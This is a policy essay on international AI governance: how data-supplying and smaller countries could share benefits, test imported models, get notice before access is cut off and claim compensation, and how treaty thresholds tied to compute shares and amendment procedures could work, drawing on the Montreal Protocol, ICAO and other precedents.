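A share of future production makes sense for vaccines because factories can make only so many doses, but a developer can give a hospital another copy of an AI model at almost no cost. An agreement on health data could instead require developers to license the resulting model free or cheaply to public hospitals in every country that supplied records. The hospitals would still need computers to run it. The offer should include support, updates and tests on local patients, because the model might not work for the people a clinic treats.

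Money is harder to divide. If a company paid €1 million in royalties to the three hospitals in the earlier example and they split it by number of patients, the smallest would receive €100,000. That would be too little if its records were the only reason the model worked outside rich countries. With thousands of sources, nobody could reliably say how much each had contributed.

Governments have tried to avoid that calculation for genetic data from plants, animals and microbes. Large companies that benefit from such data are expected to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into the Cali Fund, launched in February 2025, regardless of which sequences they used. A company with revenue of €2 billion would pay €2 million based on revenue. The fund does not cover human data. Contributions are voluntary, so companies had little reason to hurry, and few paid in the first months. A similar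 levy on medical AI would be simple to calculate, but it would have to be compulsory to raise much.

China's regulation shows that a large country can demand benefits in exchange for access without joining with other countries. Chinese researchers must take a real part in joint projects that use Chinese genetic resources, and the foreign and Chinese partners share any patents. Foreign companies accept these terms because they want access to a huge population and market. Rwanda or Laos could copy these rules, but a company might go elsewhere. Smaller countries would bargain better as a group with one standard contract, which is roughly what the African countries want for pathogens.

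An agreement also has to decide who counts as the supplier. A government might trade its citizens' records for cloud computing credits that never reach a hospital, and patients who object may have no way to refuse. Existing benefit-sharing treaties offer little guidance, since the Nagoya Protocol of 2010 covers genetic resources but excludes human ones. A right to opt out, like the EU's, would protect patients who object. The terms could also direct most of the return to the health services that collected the data, and require governments to publish the contracts so that patients can see what their records were traded for.

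## What would protect smaller countries?

A country that only buys AI has less to bargain with than one with valuable health records, which can ask for something in return for sharing them. Other governments may write the standards for the systems the buying country uses, and it may have no means of testing those systems. A foreign government could cut off a service that the country's hospitals rely on. People injured by a system built abroad may have nobody they can realistically sue.

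An agreement could protect smaller countries through voting rules, shared testing, notice before access is cut off and a duty to pay for damage. Each measure would require the larger powers to give something up, and testing would also need funding.

### What governments have asked for

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements that eleven governments made in September 2026. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Several larger countries that import most of their AI made related requests. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a proposed capacity-building fund, and Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria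 was more suspicious of arguments about risk and said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

Leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum agreed on their first joint position on AI around the same time. According to PINA's *Pacific Leaders set AI rules, push stronger digital connectivity* (2026), they want to protect Pacific languages, cultures and traditional knowledge, keep meaningful human oversight, and build the region's own skills. They will consider a regional governance framework in 2027. AI already helps some of these countries. Kiribati used it to monitor fishing and recovered about $2 million in fines, but Kanni Wignaraja of the UN Development Programme told IPS that such gains were "wins within a system the Pacific did not design".

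These requests are mostly for influence, skills and money. As Jahangir and Hendrix quote them, none of the eleven governments asked for compensation for harm or for notice before a service ends, although the United States had cut off two leading models three months earlier. The quotations are only a few lines each, so the governments may have asked for more in their full speeches.

### A say in the rules

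A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance, while seven countries, all developed, belonged to every one (Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025)). The Global Dialogue has since given every UN member a seat, but it makes no rules. Voting would matter much more in a body that could set a test standard or a compute threshold.

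Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India. Singapore's digital minister put the membership of the Forum of Small States at about 108 (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*). That is about 56% of the UN's 193 members, enough to pass an ordinary resolution if they all voted together. Important questions require a two-thirds majority, and if every UN member voted, the small states would be about 21 votes short.

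Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but most of the Assembly's resolutions are not binding, which is partly why large countries tolerate the system. The United States would have little reason to join a body in which countries with no AI industry could impose binding rules on American companies. The World AI Cooperation Organization also gives each member one vote, and the United States has not joined.

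The International Monetary Fund uses weighted voting, in which a country's votes depend mainly on its financial contribution. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes and Tuvalu about 0.03%. The most important decisions need 85%, so the United States can block them alone. This arrangement keeps powerful countries involved, but it would work badly for AI. If votes were based on supercomputing power, the UN panel's figures would give the United States 75% and China 15%, leaving about 190 other countries to share the remaining 10%. The United States could then pass any decision that required a two-thirds majority by itself.

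An AI agreement could reserve seats for smaller countries on its governing board, as the Green Climate Fund does. The fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, gives those countries 12 of its 24 board seats, including one for small island states and one for the least developed countries. A reserved seat gives small states early information and a chance to object, but one vote in 24 cannot block much.

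The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals has a stronger rule. Its parties can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. An AI body could similarly divide its members into states with frontier developers and states without. If it had 4 states with frontier developers and 36 without, a new testing standard would need at least 27 votes, including 3 from the first group and 19 from the second. Neither group could impose a standard on the other. However, deadlock would be more likely, which is a serious drawback when compute thresholds need frequent revision.

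### Testing what a country imports

A health ministry with two AI specialists cannot test every chatbot that companies offer its clinics. Small countries have a similar problem with medicines, and WHO has helped by assessing some medicines for them since 2001. It can share its confidential reports with national regulators, who aim to decide within 90 days whether to allow the medicine.

A shared AI evaluation centre could work in much the same way. It would run expensive tests once, such as whether safeguards resist attack, and give its members the detailed results. Each country would still decide what to buy. The centre could also run tests that Britain or the United States probably never would, such as whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice in Samoan or Tongan. If it cost a hypothetical $6 million a year and had 15 members, equal shares would be $400,000 each. That would be a lot for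 Tuvalu, so the members would need a sliding scale or an outside donor.

The centre would also need access to the models. To get it, members could agree that their public hospitals and ministries would buy only systems the centre had tested. But a developer might ignore 15 small markets, so the main agreement should include the promise of access, which larger countries could help enforce.

Britain's offer to open its AI Security Institute to other countries could be a quicker route, but the Prime Minister's Office did not say which countries qualify, who pays, or whether participating countries may choose the tests and see the full results. The offer would be most useful if a government could ask for a particular test and send staff to learn how to run it. But an institute that specialises in frontier risks may not be the right body to check a clinic's appointment system.

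A country that relied on Britain would also rely on Britain's access to American models, which developers grant voluntarily. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' report that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer had kept from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the decision "just the start of what is to come". His prediction may be too gloomy, since Anthropic let the institute test its next model early, but a small country could do nothing if he is right.

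Singapore and Rwanda have led work on written guidance, introducing the AI Playbook for Small States at the UN in September 2024. allAfrica describes it as an anthology of best practices from members of the Digital Forum of Small States, a group of digital policy leaders that began in 2022. The New Times reported beforehand that the playbook would address the secure design, development, evaluation and use of AI systems. The playbook takes account of problems such as scarce funding and small domestic markets (Rajah & Tann Asia's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States*).

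Advice from governments with similar budgets is probably more useful to Lesotho than a copy of the EU's AI Act. But a government cannot tell from a playbook whether a particular model is safe, and AI agents have become far more capable since 2024. The forum could add a standard purchasing contract that requires the supplier to test in local languages, report incidents and keep usage records. A small ministry could then demand the same terms as its neighbours without hiring lawyers to write them.

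### When access disappears

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not block only foreigners at such short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and thought the problem too minor to justify a recall.

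Everyone who used Fable 5, in the United States and abroad, therefore lost access to it. Anthropic did not break the users down by country. In an article for the Atlantic Council, Yasmine Abdillahi judged that few institutions depended on either model, because Fable 5 was so new and Mythos 5 was open only to selected partners. Anthropic's older models kept working.

The effects on Mythos users were more unequal. Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations to help them repair their systems. Ten days before the order, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 more in over 15 countries (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 of these countries, which includes Germany,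 India, Japan and New Zealand but none in Africa or Latin America. Most small countries probably had no access to Mythos before the order.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was the clearest foreign loser. Anthropic had invited it to join the programme but withdrew the invitation after the order. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept their access to Mythos Preview (TNW's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still discussing with officials how to extend Mythos to foreign partners (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

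The order set a worrying precedent because the government treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three earlier opinions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. If the new interpretation stands, the government could cut off users in any country with a single letter to a company. Abdillahi notes that putting the servers in Africa would not fully solve this, because American export controls can still apply to the company that owns the technology.

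Rules on food exports could be a model for protecting smaller countries' access to AI. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government that restricts food exports should generally give as much notice as practicable, consider the effect on importing countries' food security, and consult them if they ask. In 2022 members also agreed not to restrict food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid. An AI agreement could likewise exempt foreign hospitals and emergency services from cutoffs where possible, and otherwise require governments to give them 90 days' notice.

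No government would wait 90 days to withdraw a model that was helping someone make a biological weapon. The clause would have to allow immediate suspension in an emergency, then require written reasons within perhaps a week and a review within a month. It could also require the previous model to stay available, unless it was also dangerous. This might not have ended the June suspension much sooner, but foreign users would have learned the reason and had somewhere to appeal.

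Washington may prefer to keep its discretion over who gets access to AI models, because access is more useful as a bargaining tool if the United States can refuse it. At the G7 summit in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models, according to CEPA, a think tank. Abdillahi wants African governments to negotiate as a bloc, because building their own AI capacity could take five to ten years. About 46 governments are already funding some 135 projects to build their own, according to Kerry (2026) in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*.

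A cheaper protection is to keep a second model ready. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese open models are already popular in many developing countries because they offer good performance for the price. These models have problems, including content controls that suit the Chinese state, but nobody can remotely withdraw weights that a hospital has already downloaded. The hospital would need hardware to run the model and would have to test it before an emergency.

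### Harm from a system built abroad

If an American AI model gave patients in Lesotho the wrong doses, the patients might have to sue in California and prove that engineers there had been careless. In the 1972 space liability convention, governments removed a similar burden for victims of falling satellites.

Under the convention, a launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. A launching state is one that launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If there are several, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them. That government makes the claim through diplomats, without going to the other country's courts first. If the two sides cannot settle within a year, either can ask for a three-member commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to that.

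Canada used the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada's northern territories in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million, mostly leaving out what it would have spent anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about a fifth of Canada's costs, without admitting liability. A small country with fewer diplomats might have got less, though it might have got nothing without the convention.

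An AI version would have to define the equivalent of a launching state. Suppose the model in Lesotho came from an American developer, ran on servers in Ireland and reached the hospital through a Kenyan reseller. The treaty could make the United States and Ireland jointly liable and let them decide how to split the bill. Governments have already accepted liability for private rocket launches, though they may dislike paying for private companies' mistakes. The United States requires launch companies to carry insurance.

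It is harder to prove that an AI model caused harm than that a satellite did. Investigators could identify pieces of Cosmos 954, but a wrong dose might be due to the model, the reseller's instructions or a tired doctor. Liability without fault therefore suits events with a clear cause, such as a model breaking into foreign computers on its own. For medical errors, ordinary negligence rules may be fairer, as long as the developer has to keep records and hand them over. Open-weight models need separate rules, because the developer may have had no control over the person who removed the safeguards.

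The oil tanker treaties may be a better model than the space convention. A shipowner is liable for most spills without proof of fault, up to a limit, and larger tankers must be insured. If the damage exceeds the limit, an international fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea pays additional compensation. A similar fund for AI, financed by frontier developers, would let Lesotho make a claim without having to put diplomatic pressure on the United States.

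The Paris Declaration's call for clearer laws on large-scale damage, including damage across borders, is much vaguer. Its signatories affirmed that everyone involved in AI has responsibilities that depend on their role, and policymakers wanted the law to give companies legal certainty as well as protect the people affected. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands does not specify whether victims must prove fault, which courts would hear their claims or who would pay. Harm at one hospital would probably not count as large-scale. Sierra Leone signed the declaration and could press the other signatories for details, but the United States, where many of the most likely defendants are based, did not sign.

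### Guarantees and money

A right to test imported AI is of little use to a ministry that cannot pay testers. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, has asked for international commitments in general to come with financing and measurable progress (South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026)). Singapore's Teo welcomed a UN report on ways to pay for AI capacity-building, but its options are voluntary, so small countries could not count on the money.

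The strongest precedent for binding help is the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. China and India were reluctant to join the protocol because replacing ozone-damaging chemicals would cost them money, and richer countries had done most of the damage. In 1990 governments agreed to create the fund with $160 million for its first three years, and up to $240 million if more developing countries joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

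The fund pays the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needed $1.2 million of new equipment but would save $200,000 by using it, the fund could pay the remaining $1 million. It also helps pay for small government offices that manage the work in more than 140 countries. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee, so the donors cannot outvote the recipients.

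Donors have given the fund more than $4 billion since 1991 and agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026. By 2010, developing countries had ended nearly all their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The fund was only part of the reason, since chemical companies had developed substitutes and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

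An AI fund of the same size would have about $322 million a year. Giving $1 million a year to each of the 108 members of the Forum of Small States would use a third of that. Each grant might pay for a few specialists and a share of a regional testing centre, but it would not pay for a frontier model.

Progress would be harder to measure than with ozone, where officials could count tonnes of chemicals. An AI fund could count how many systems a country had tested in its own languages before its hospitals used them. The fund would also need to reserve money for small countries. The ozone fund spent heavily in China because China made and used so much of the chemicals the protocol controlled. An AI fund that paid according to the size of a country's AI industry would give Tuvalu almost nothing.

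Persuading donors to pay may be the biggest difficulty. Rich countries paid to protect the ozone layer partly because new refrigerators in China and India could have undone their own efforts. They have a less obvious reason to care whether a clinic in Lesotho uses a bad chatbot. Small states would have more leverage if an agreement relied on them to register AI chips or inspect data centres, since a developer could otherwise move its training to their territory.

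The objection about money applies to testing but much less to the other protections. Votes, notice before a cut-off and a right to compensation would help a small country even without outside funding, although it would need a few officials to use them. For duties that cost money, negotiators could copy another part of the Montreal Protocol. Under that treaty, developing countries' compliance depends partly on receiving the promised finance and technology, and a country that cannot comply because help has not arrived can notify the other parties. They then cannot begin proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem.

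## Which countries must join, and how could the rules keep up?

A promise to give notice before cutting off access to a model, or to pay for damage the model causes, is worth little to Lesotho if the developer's home country has not joined the agreement. Negotiators therefore have to decide which countries must join. They also need a way to update the technical rules, because a test or compute threshold chosen in 2026 may be useless by 2028.

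### A club, a coalition or a universal treaty

The smallest useful agreement would be between the United States and China. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese institutions produced 35, while the rest of the world produced 13, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Two governments can settle details faster than all 193 UN members, and fewer people would see sensitive test results.

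But a club of two would not control its own suppliers. At several steps in the chip supply chain, one company has at least 80% of the world market. Two of these companies are ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, and if they stayed outside the agreement, they could keep supplying anyone who ignored it. Developers could also move their data centres, and Gulf states are already offering energy and capital to attract them (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). So the club would soon need help from countries that had no part in writing its rules.

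Taiwan is especially hard to include because it is not a UN member and China regards it as Chinese territory. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". Tanner and colleagues report that Taiwan also endorsed the principles of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, in a separate joint statement. An agreement that tracked chips would need a similar arrangement for Taiwan.

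A group of willing countries, such as the nine behind the Paris Declaration, can start without waiting for the United States or China, but it would have no control over most of the industry. Shared tests and incident reports are useful even if few countries take part. The lack of control is a much bigger problem for a limit on training, because members would hold back their own developers while the leading developers elsewhere carried on.

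The main argument for a universal treaty is legitimacy. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that rules made by clubs of countries would reflect the power of the few countries and companies that build AI. They cite a UN agency's finding that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs. They concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. A universal treaty would probably also be weaker, because every government whose consent is needed can ask for an exception. A long list of signatures could be misleading, because a country with no large data centres gives up almost nothing by accepting a cap on AI training.

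Governments can start with one of these and change later. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the day it opened in 1987, and every UN member has since joined.

### What share of computing power should a treaty need?

The World AI Cooperation Organization needs three ratifications to take effect, and the Council of Europe's convention needs five. For a limit on training, which countries ratify matters more than how many. Negotiators could therefore require ratification by states that hold a certain share of the world's computing power.

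The Panel puts 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. A country can block the treaty alone if the required share is more than all the others hold together:

United States: 100 − 75 = 25, so it can block any threshold above 25%

China: 100 − 15 = 85, so it can block any threshold above 85%

A treaty that needed states with two-thirds of the computing power to join before it took effect could start without China but not without the United States, because all other countries together have only 25%. A 90% threshold would require both. The two countries together have exactly 90%, so whether they needed a third could depend on a small rounding error.

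The two-thirds rule would also let the United States bring the treaty into force by itself, so negotiators should require a minimum number of countries to join. A coalition without the United States or China could never reach a threshold above 10%, so it would have to base its threshold on the number of members instead.

These shares are uncertain. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found the same percentages for March 2025, but their data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They think the distribution is broadly representative, but warn that a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it. If an American company rents out a data centre in Norway, negotiators would have to decide which country its computing power counts towards. The choice could matter, since five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power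 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

China's share is especially important for a 90% threshold. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11%, measured by the power the chips draw. At 11%, China could block the treaty because the others would have only 89%, but at 9% it could not. Both governments would therefore have a reason to argue about how the share is measured.

Fixing the shares in the treaty text would end that argument, as the Montreal Protocol did using 1986 consumption. AI figures would go out of date much sooner. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the capacity counted two years earlier would be only about 9% of the current total.

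### Why the test-ban treaty is stuck

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states on a specific list ratify it. These states took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear reactors at the time. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 are not among them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

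The rule has the sensible purpose of ensuring that no nuclear power gives up testing while a rival continues. But it gives each of the 44 countries, including North Korea, a veto. India objected to being on the list and saw the rule as an attempt to coerce it.

The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. It took effect on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after governments adopted it. The United States was the largest single consumer, with roughly 30%, so it could not have stopped the protocol alone by refusing to join. Computing power is much more concentrated than consumption of those chemicals was, so a two-thirds rule based on computing power would give the United States a veto over an AI agreement.

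A share rule can also give one reluctant country a lot of bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after ratification by developed countries that produced 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, with 36%, pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified it in late 2004, a few months after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. China would be in a similar position under a 90% rule if the United States had already joined.

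None of these rules stops a country from leaving later. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect in less than a year, but the United States has since left it twice, most recently on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records. An AI treaty could suspend its limits automatically if withdrawals reduced membership below the original share. This would reassure states that feared being held back alone, but one departure could then lift the limits for everyone.

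Splitting the treaty may work better. Incident reporting and common tests could begin after, say, ten ratifications, while a cap on training would take effect only once states with 90% of computing power had ratified. Useful work could then start while the hardest negotiations continued.

### What could bring in states that hold out?

The Montreal Protocol made it expensive for countries to stay outside the treaty. Members could not import the original controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990, or export them to non-members from 1993. Members later banned imports from non-members of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Each new member shrank the market outside the treaty, which gave other countries more reason to join. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992, probably in part because of the trade limits.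 Non-members could be exempted from the limits if they showed that they were complying anyway.

The members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that this was impractical, partly because customs officers could not tell which boards had been cleaned that way. An AI agreement would face a similar problem. Governments could refuse to sell chips to a country outside the agreement, or keep that country's untested chatbots off their markets, but they could hardly identify every drug or car part that the country's engineers had designed with a banned model.

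Trade limits would put much less pressure on China than on a smaller country, because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips and so has less left to withhold. Smugglers also get around these restrictions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that they brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. Washington might do better to offer looser export controls in return for joining, though it would have to reverse a policy that has support in both parties.

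Tying market access to regulatory oversight has worked well in aviation. In 2021 the American regulator found that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the authority improved its oversight in 2023. An AI agreement could similarly let developers under a competent regulator sell in every member state without repeating the basic tests.

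Poorer countries may need help rather than pressure. The Montreal Protocol has a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries comply, and it gave those that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years. In an AI agreement, extra time would be reasonable for administrative tasks such as setting up a chip register. It should not apply to the training limit, because developers could then train above the limit in the countries that had been given longer.

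Governments can also make their duties depend on what others do. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, but to allow 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. An AI treaty could similarly raise its cap on model size if a country outside the treaty trained a larger model. Members would risk less by joining, but they would need a way to detect such a model, and a false alarm could restart the race to build larger ones.

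The United States may be more willing to join a treaty when its companies expect to gain from it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that contribute to global warming. In 2020, President Trump signed a domestic law on these chemicals that Congress had passed with support from both parties (Rabe, 2026). The Senate approved the amendment by a large majority in 2022. American manufacturers already had substitutes to sell. Similarly, a frontier developer might support an AI treaty if it thought it could pass strict tests more easily than its rivals.

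### Changing the rules without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol's members can use a decision called an adjustment to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Someone must propose the adjustment at least six months before the meeting where members decide on it. The members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, vote under the double-majority rule that protects both developed and developing countries. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice goes out, and no parliament has to ratify it.

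The members have used this power to tighten the limits on CFCs. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end nearly all use in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment entered into force about 26 months after it was adopted, and the US Senate approved it only after six years.

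For AI, this distinction makes the original definitions very important. Members could lower a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP by adjustment. But if the treaty counted only the computing used in pretraining, and developers began to get most of their improvements from later stages, members would need an amendment to close the gap. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers already disagree about whether a threshold should include those later stages. Drafters would be wise to cover them from the start, even if the first limit on them is generous.

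ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, uses a looser system. Its council of 36 states adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and a standard takes effect unless a majority of the 193 members object. A government that can't or won't comply must tell ICAO how its rules differ from the standard. Other countries then know what to expect, and they don't have to recognise that country's aircraft or pilot certificates if these fall below the minimum.

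This flexibility would work well for AI test methods. Kenya, for example, could adopt a common test and file a difference saying that it used its own questions in Kiswahili. The same flexibility would work badly for a cap on training runs, since the United States could file a difference saying that it allowed runs ten times as large. Negotiators could use ICAO's method for tests and the Montreal method for limits.

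Neither is quick by the standards of AI. The Panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, this is how far the systems would advance during each procedure:

| Procedure | Time needed | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty amendment** (Kigali) | About 26 months to take effect | 13–90 times |
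| **New aviation standard** | Typically about 2 years to adopt | 11–64 times |
| **Montreal adjustment** | At least a year, including notice | 3–8 times |
| **Emergency aviation rule** (lithium batteries, 2016) | 39 days | 1.1–1.2 times |

The last row shows that an international body can act fast when the danger is specific. On 22 February 2016 ICAO's council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, because they could start fires that the aircraft's systems could not put out. The ban took effect on 1 April. ICAO took much longer over the more complicated problem of tracking aircraft over the oceans. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, but a standard requiring airlines to track aircraft there every 15 minutes did not apply until November 2018.

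Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think compute thresholds may need revision every couple of months. An assembly of governments is unlikely to act that often, but members could agree in advance on a formula for lowering the threshold. If training became three times as efficient each year, the threshold could fall by about 9% a month, from 10²⁵ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after a year. Governments would then vote only to stop the decline or change its rate. The rate would be hard to choose because estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from threefold to sixtyfold. A technical body with emergency powers, like the one in the Scher draft, could correct a poorly chosen rate between meetings.

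Fast international decisions can still meet resistance within member countries. In 2006 a US appeals court held that American courts could not enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for a pesticide, because Congress had not made it law. The case did not concern an adjustment, but American developers would study it before complying with a new international threshold.

### Do treaties change what states do?

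Negotiating a treaty is worthwhile only if it changes how states behave. In the broadest test of whether treaties do this, a review by Hoffman and colleagues, only trade and finance treaties consistently worked. The team screened 24,096 records from 11 databases to find its studies, according to an article by Hoffman for Democracy Without Borders.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement showed promise but complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This gives reason to doubt that reporting duties alone would restrain AI developers. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weakened the text to satisfy more countries. The evidence on size is only suggestive, but it favours starting with a club or a coalition.

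Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that the negotiations themselves influence governments. If so, declarations may achieve more than their lack of legal force suggests. Alternatively, governments may sign once they have already decided to change.

Researchers have long disagreed about how to tell whether treaties change states' behaviour. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that treaties mostly screen states rather than constrain them, because the countries that join would have complied anyway. Britain, for example, would readily sign a treaty on testing frontier models because it already tests them, so its compliance afterwards would be weak evidence that the treaty worked. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied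 that a treaty can do both, and that screening did not account for most of the difference between the two sides' results. In *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018), Chilton and Posner raised a related doubt about newer studies that found benefits from human rights treaties, since human rights may have been improving over time for other reasons.

Corrections of this kind usually make treaties look worse, so they do not weaken Hoffman's conclusion. It still calls for caution, because an average over many treaties is a poor guide to one with unusually strong rules, and the review could include only effects that somebody had measured. A treaty that prevented one catastrophe might barely affect the statistics. Failing to find an effect also does not show that there was none.

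Even the Montreal Protocol's success is open to question. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut their CFC emissions by more than the protocol required before it took effect, which suggests they were acting in their own interest. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found that the protocol increased science and innovation on CFC substitutes. On this view, the treaty helped make its goals cheaper to reach, so low costs at the start cannot fully explain its success.

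An AI treaty could have a similar effect if developers had to show that a larger model was safe before training it. They would have a strong commercial reason to pay for research on controlling such models. But chemical companies needed only another gas that would cool a refrigerator, and they had some idea of where to look. AI developers might spend just as much and still not find a reliable way to control a superintelligence.
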